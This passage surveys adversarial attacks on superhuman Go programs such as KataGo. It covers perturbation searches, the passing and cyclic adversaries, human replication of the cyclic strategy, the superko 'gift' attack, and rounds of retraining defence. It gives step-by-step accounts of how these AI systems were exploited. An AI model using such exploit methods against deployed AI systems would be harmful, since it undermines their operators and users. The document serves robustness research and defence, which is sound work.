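Programs also occasionally miscount a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones. A group with no liberties is captured. In some unusual positions, programs have failed to detect that a very large group could be captured on the next move, a threat that an intermediate human player would see at once. KataGo calculates liberties separately and gives them to its network.

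Programs also tend to miss the unusual moves required in some variations of the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening sequence associated with the professional Mi Yuting. Wu added a large collection of these variations to KataGo's training, but other programs still misplay some of them.

Go programs have usually not trained against mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. The strategy wins only occasionally, because a game is long and an ordinary good move often breaks the symmetry by chance.

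Ladders are the best evidence in this list that search does not remove every simple mistake. But none of these weaknesses gave an opponent a reliable way to beat KataGo. Somebody also had to notice each problem before it could be repaired, so the repairs offered no protection against unknown flaws.

### A position built to confuse KataGo

Wang and colleagues also built a board position by hand that is easy for a human and hard for KataGo. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by joining them, which traps a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black should join those two immediately. Otherwise, Black should join any two that are still separate.

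Black can always win from this position, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suspected that the position is difficult because Black must answer correctly over a long sequence of moves, and a single missed reply lets White cut the columns apart. If Black had to find 20 replies, even a 2.5% chance of missing each one would make it lose about 40% of its games.

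This test shows that a superhuman program can fail at a task that humans find trivial. An opponent may still be unable to exploit the failure, because KataGo might never allow such a position to arise in a real game.

### Adding meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues searched for such failures automatically in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference. Then they checked whether the added stones changed a Go program's estimate of who was winning or led it to choose a losing move.

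To decide whether a stone was meaningless, they used a strong program as an examiner: KataGo with 800 simulations per move. Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the player to move will win from position $s$. Let $F(s,a)$ be the same position with the extra stone $a$ and the same player to move. The stone is meaningless if

$$|V(s) - V(F(s,a))| \le 0.1$$

Placing the extra stone is worth hardly more than passing. The researchers added stones only inside territory that one side already controlled, which made them easier for humans to check. When they added two stones, one was black and the other white, and the position with both also had to have nearly the same value as the original.

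The extra stones could also mislead the examiner, since it used the same kind of network as the programs under test. The team therefore made it evaluate the best move from the original position as well. If that move still worked, the examiner would usually detect this after evaluating the resulting position.

There were two kinds of attack:

- In a value attack, the target program's estimate had to be within 0.15 of the examiner's before the change and at least 0.5 away from it afterwards.
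- In a policy attack, the target had to choose a good move before the change and a much worse one afterwards. The second move had to reduce the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning by at least 0.5.

Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, too many for the examiner to evaluate with a full search, so the researchers used a shortcut. The examiner's estimate could change by at most 0.1, and the target's new estimate had to differ from the examiner's new estimate by at least 0.5. The target's new estimate therefore had to differ from the examiner's original estimate by at least 0.4.

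Suppose the examiner originally gave the player an 80% chance of winning. If the target gives 50% after the change, the difference is only 0.3, and the program can discard the position without running the examiner again. If the target gives 30%, the difference is 0.5, so the program has to run the examiner on the position. This shortcut eliminated more than 99% of candidates. Together with a faster way of finding meaningless stones, it usually made the search over 100 times faster than checking everything.

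### Success rates with and without search

Lan and colleagues tested four Go programs without search on 99 games by humans and computers. With two extra stones, attacks on move choices and attacks on value estimates each succeeded in at least 92% of games against every program. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four, and its move choices were the hardest to disrupt. But its value estimates were easier to disrupt than those of two weaker programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so stronger programs were not always more robust.

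The team then let KataGo search, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table shows how often an attack with two stones succeeded.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Value attack | Policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo chose a losing move in 58% of games at 50 simulations. In the detailed results, that share is 68%, and 58% is the figure for the value attack.

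These percentages correspond to 11 and 13 games out of 19, so they are rough estimates. An attack counted as successful if it worked on just one of the many altered positions from a game, so a 58% success rate is compatible with KataGo judging almost all of those positions correctly. The researchers did not test KataGo with more than 50 simulations in this experiment. They pointed out that another DeepMind program, MuZero, was already superhuman with 50, but the falling success rates suggest that more search would have protected KataGo further.

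To check that the mistakes were obvious, three amateur players, ranging from 2 kyu to 5 dan, examined 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after longer thought. They could confirm every losing move the target made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search, because the remaining mistakes were subtler.

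### Whether an opponent could force such a position

Wang and colleagues objected that these altered positions were unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the current board. When an attacker adds a stone of KataGo's own colour, the history implies that KataGo chose a move that looks poor. An attacker that could control KataGo's moves would also not need a subtle trick, since it could make KataGo resign.

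Lan and colleagues found that KataGo's network relied too heavily on the most recent move. In one example, KataGo missed a large capture after they added two stones elsewhere, but its network found the capture if the last move in the history was close to it. They then averaged the network's move probabilities over two versions of the history with the moves in different orders, which reduced the success rate of the policy attack from 84% to 58% with one extra stone and from 100% to 89% with two. Some of the errors therefore came from the artificial history, but most remained after this correction.

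Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they could find bad positions but could not steer a program into them. They suggested training an agent against a particular program, using the positions they had found as a guide. Their attack showed that KataGo's network made simple mistakes close to ordinary positions, but an adversary would still have to bring them about using only its own moves.

### Predictions for an attack on a superhuman Go program

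The results published before November 2022 support six predictions:

1. **An adversary will beat the program's network when it plays without search.** Gleave told Filan that he suspected this, and the attack on AlphaZero without search later supported him.
2. **Search will make the attack harder but will not prevent it.** Gleave expected the difficulty, and the attacker in *Approximate Exploitability* still won most of its games against AlphaZero with 800 simulations.
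3. **The adversary will need far less training than its victim and will play badly against others.** This follows from the robot experiments by Gleave and colleagues, but conflicts with the reading of the spinning-top argument on which only strong players should beat KataGo.
4. **An adversary that starts from random play will need to practise on weaker versions of the program.** Timbers and colleagues' attacker could not learn to beat their stronger chess agents, while a gradual increase in search helped against AlphaZero in Go.
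5. **The adversary may win through passing and scoring.** Timbers and colleagues' attacker did so in 2020.
6. **Retraining the program will stop the original adversary, but a new one will succeed.** Gleave and colleagues found this with the simulated runner.

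## How the Go attacks tested the earlier findings

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues first reported an adversary that beat KataGo's network in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. Lan and colleagues objected that these wins depended on the scoring rule. Wang's team then blocked this attack and trained a second adversary, which captured large groups of stones and won even when KataGo used search. The two attacks confirmed most of the earlier predictions but contradicted the view that only a strong player could beat a superhuman program.

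### Fixed-victim training with tree search

The Go attacks combine two earlier methods. An adversary with a randomly initialised network plays against a fixed victim, as in the 2019 robot experiment. It chooses its moves by tree search and trains its network on the results, as AlphaZero does.

The search draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network, much as ISMCTS-BR does with its victim, and Wang's team describes the two projects as concurrent. When the search averages the values of positions, it leaves out unfinished positions in which KataGo is to move. The adversary's network learns only from the adversary's turns, so it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A more accurate version of the search also simulates KataGo's search, but it needs far more computation, so the team trained with the simpler version, at 600 visits per move.

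Like Timbers and colleagues, Wang's team made its victim stronger in stages, but it varied the network as well as the amount of search, starting with older, weaker versions of KataGo. The adversary could also learn from games it lost because it was trained with KataGo's method, which also teaches a network to predict details such as who will own each point of the board.

### The passing attack and the scoring rule

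The first adversary secures one corner and leaves scattered stones across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passes, the adversary passes in reply, and the game ends. Tromp-Taylor scoring treats every remaining stone as alive, so the adversary scores its corner, and its scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring most of its own area.

The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Wang and colleagues rate the network's play without search at the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

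A 2022 attack on KataGo confirmed Gleave's suspicion that an adversary could beat a strong network that did not search. It won through passing, as the 2020 attack by Timbers and colleagues had. But Lan and colleagues pointed out that players normally apply Tromp-Taylor scoring only after capturing all the dead stones. They argued that the adversary still loses to KataGo if the final positions are judged realistically.

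Wang's team replied that KataGo had trained with this rule and that they had configured it to play under the rule, with its optional features for human-style play turned off. KataGo trains under many rule sets and receives the current one as an input. David Wu, its creator, estimated that games under the rules used in the tests made up a few percent of its training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differed only in irrelevant ways.

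The reply establishes that KataGo made a real error under the rules of the match, but not that it misjudged which stones could survive. Lan's objection therefore still limits what can be concluded from the wins about its skill at Go. The flaw was also easy to find. A hand-written opponent that played random moves near the edge won 45% of games when KataGo's network played black without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that played entirely random moves. The simulated runner of 2019, by contrast, beat its random opponent more than 99% of the time.

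A small amount of search, 32 visits per move, was enough to stop the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it also simulated KataGo's search.

### The cyclic attack

The team next changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside territory that the opponent could never take. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. Wang's team repeated the attack against this patched version, and the new adversary learned a different method:

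1. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed ring.
2. It gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo takes most of the board and appears to be far ahead.
3. KataGo fails to rescue the ring, although it often could do so by capturing the small group inside.
4. The adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

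In one game the team analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring. A player with only a few months' experience might have found the necessary move.

The adversary also beat KataGo without the patch, as the table shows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

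Lan's objection does not apply to these wins, because the adversary captures the ring and so does not rely on how the players treat dead stones at the end of the game. The victim was also clearly superhuman. The team estimates that KataGo surpasses the best human players once it uses more than 128 visits.

If the players took each colour equally often, the result at 4,096 visits means KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. The 72% win rate at ten million visits gives a lower bound of 0.44. That rate comes from only 50 games, however, so the true win rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%.

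### How much protection search gave

Gleave had expected search to make an attack much harder, though he had not ruled one out. Search did lower the adversary's win rate, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, tested whether more search could correct KataGo's mistakes. He took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo's top choice was a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000 visits, its top choice was a winning move in eight.

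The adversary adapted as it trained against more search. In games against KataGo at ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves separated KataGo's decisive mistake from the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and let it search each one for a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move every time.

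### The cost of the attack

Training the final cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024; presented at AAAI in 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used more compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

The robot adversaries of 2019 needed less than 3% of their victims' training timesteps. The prediction that an attacker needs far less training than its victim also held for KataGo, though by a smaller margin when KataGo used search. Much of the compute went to running KataGo's search during training games. The adversary needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo.

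Search made the attack take roughly five to seven times as much training compute. The adversary first beat the network playing without search after 164 V100-days. It took 750 V100-days to reach a 65% win rate against the patched version at 4,096 visits, and 1,206 to reach 94%.

Earlier results had also suggested that an attacker starting from random play would need to practise on weaker versions of its target. The cyclic adversary trained in 28 stages, against opponents ranging from an early KataGo network without search to the strongest one with 131,072 visits. This fits the prediction, but Wang's team did not report a comparison run without the intermediate stages.

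Starting an adversary from a strong player did not help. When Tseng and colleagues gave an adversary KataGo's own weights and trained it against the same KataGo network, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. This resembled a 2019 result in which normal opponents failed to improve against a fixed robot, while adversaries that started from random play found its weakness.

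### An adversary that loses to beginners

Gleave and colleagues' robots had won through behaviour that seemed useless against anyone else, and the Go adversaries fit this pattern well. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. A public version of the cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games on the KGS Go server and reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

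In these games, the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it modeled the humans poorly. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the adversary often struggled even against other versions of KataGo.

The results contradict what Wang's team had expected from the spinning-top argument, which was that contests involving players as capable as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Instead there is a cycle in which KataGo would beat the novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Such cycles may be common at middling skill levels, but this one includes a player far stronger than the best humans.

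Stronger KataGo networks were not consistently harder to exploit. As the cyclic adversary improved against the strong networks, its win rate against a much weaker, early network fell. The team attributes this to unnecessary defensive moves that the early network often made when it was ahead, some of which happened to save its stones. Tseng and colleagues later trained two new Go programs from scratch and found that both became stronger and more vulnerable to the cyclic attack during training.

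Czarnecki and colleagues' experiments on tiny boards could not have revealed this cycle, because the cyclic adversary beats KataGo only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

Czarnecki and colleagues' picture still describes ordinary competition well. Different KataGo networks keep roughly the same order of strength as their search increases, and Wang's team relied on transitivity to estimate how KataGo would do against professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues had also warned that training can produce weak strategies of this kind. The mistake was to assume that no weak player could beat the best one because results were regular among players who try to play well.

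### Confidence in lost positions

In 2020, the AlphaZero-style Go agent had rated a losing pass as a certain win. KataGo made the same error against the passing adversary. In a sample of 250 games, its network always put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but KataGo lost 247 of them. The network predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

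Against the cyclic adversary, KataGo typically predicts that it will win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. Its confidence often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

Wang's team tested whether the ring itself was responsible by changing one or two stones to break it, while keeping the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many KataGo networks then evaluated the position very differently. Tseng and colleagues ran a similar test on another program, using an 11-by-11 board. The program put White's chance of winning at 79.9%, although Black was winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

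These paired positions are better evidence about the cause than the unusual activations recorded in 2019, because the positions in each pair differ only in a small, known way. They serve the same purpose as masking the robot's view of its opponent. Wang's team also found that two or three groups of units in the 26th layer of KataGo's network responded differently when the ring was broken. The team did not alter those units to see whether KataGo's judgement would improve, so the units may reflect the error without causing it.

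David Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about a group from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could return to its starting point without the network detecting this. The network would then count the same liberties several times and judge the group to be very safe.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Earlier researchers had not predicted that one attack would work against several superhuman programs developed independently. Lim and Soh had found that some adversaries could mislead robots they had not trained against, but those robots had all learned the same task in nearly the same way.

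*Transfer*, another page on the project's website, reports games that the cyclic adversary played against two other open-source Go programs without further training. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These win rates are low, but they are remarkable for a player at beginner level. The adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

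A human attacker, Pelrine, did much better. He studied the adversary's games, then used its strategy without computer assistance to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a customised KataGo. In the other game he captured the ring but lost on points. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human would almost certainly beat anyone.

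Other players have since used the strategy against several programs, including FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. Human players had exploited OpenAI's Dota 2 bots in 2017 and 2019 with tricks they found themselves, whereas in Go a learning program found the weakness and a person worked out how to use it. Once someone understands the strategy, they can attack a program without access to its network, so keeping a program private is a weak defence.

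### KataGo's retraining

In mid-December 2022, David Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. He chose these positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same ring with a different number of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against the newest network without search, and it lost all 400 games in one test against the same network with search.

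Wang's team then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100-days against the retrained networks. Against the May 2023 network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits, and it still won by capturing rings. A 47% win rate is too low by itself to prove that the network is exploitable, but a beginner should win far less often. The team guessed from the training trend that reaching 90% would take about 10,000 V100-days.

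However, later attacks on newer networks did better with less compute. Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received at least three times as much of this special training. The table combines their results with those of Wang's team. The compute column includes all the training an adversary inherited from earlier versions.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's compute, as share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
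|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

Between the last two networks, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. This defended against the adversaries that had produced those positions. The win rate of the December 2023 cyclic adversary fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games. Tseng's team then trained the May 2023 adversary for only 293 more V100-days against the new network. The adversary learned to make KataGo form a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

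The simulated runner had gone through the same sequence, but its new adversaries won in a different way, by tripping it. Most of the successful attacks on KataGo are variations on a single idea. A human who can defend against one cyclic attack can defend against the rest, but KataGo evidently did not learn a rule general enough to cover them.

### The gift attack

The gift attack is the exception, since it does not involve a ring. It uses the superko rule, which prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier board position:

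1. The adversary sets up a place where KataGo can add a stone and thereby offer two stones for capture.
2. KataGo makes this pointless move, and the adversary takes both stones.
3. KataGo needs to take one stone back, but doing so would recreate an earlier position, so the move is illegal.
4. One of the adversary's groups, which had seemed dead, survives and wins the game.

KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves. The move would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

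More search protects well against this attack, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against the network alone but failed at 256 and 512 visits. He thinks the attacker has to get KataGo to search that part of the board far enough to offer the stones, but not so far that it finds the consequences.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

David Wu had mixed only a small number of attack positions into KataGo's training, partly to preserve the program's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive defence. They trained KataGo against the current adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They repeated this for nine rounds.

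In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary when playing with 256 visits, and it could still beat the older ones. But the adversary trained after the final defence won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. Training that adversary took 26% as much compute in total as training the defended KataGo.

The defence had also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The original 2022 network won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits, so an ordinary opponent showed the defended network to be more exploitable than the adversary did. The adversary's 59% is notable mainly because its method works so poorly against other opponents.

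The team trained two more adversaries outside this sequence to test the defence. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The training had therefore made the program harder to beat at high search for an adversary without access to the intermediate versions. The final adversary from the nine rounds did much better against the same program, so those low figures are not the most an attacker can achieve.

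Training adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 V100-days over the nine rounds, compared with 282 for training the defences. These results support Gleave's concern about how much compute a larger retraining defence would need, but they don't show whether a much larger collection of attacks would eventually make KataGo robust.

### A program with a different network

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of points. This could explain why they share a weakness involving a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

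The new program won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits, where the team estimated it was slightly superhuman, it lost 78% of games to a version of the original cyclic adversary trained further against it. Even without that training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. Pelrine found this program the easiest of the new victims to beat by hand.

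The weakness therefore does not depend on a convolutional network. Tseng's team suspects the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that judge groups the same way it does. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because the new program also used AlphaZero-style search and training. It also does not show that the attack took little computing power relative to the victim, since the adversary, including its inherited training, had used more than four times as much as this comparatively small program.

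### Superhuman programs in other games

Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo networks up to the one from May 2024. A larger and stronger type of KataGo network came out that month, but they did not attack it because their modified software could not yet run it. Resistance to old cyclic adversaries would not show that the larger networks also resist new ones.

No adversarial policy in the studies described here beat a strong chess engine. The only chess program that lost to a learned adversary was a partly trained version of the weak agent from 2020. In poker, Slumbot lost heavily to several best-response methods, but local best response failed to beat DeepStack, which had beaten professional players. Neither Wang's team nor Tseng's attacked a chess, shogi or poker program.

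Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A ring of stones has no obvious counterpart in chess, so an attacker would have to find a different weakness there. Both teams suggest that training against a population of opponents, or with methods designed to approach an equilibrium, might produce more robust programs. One such method has reached a high level in the board game Stratego, but neither team trained an adversary against it.
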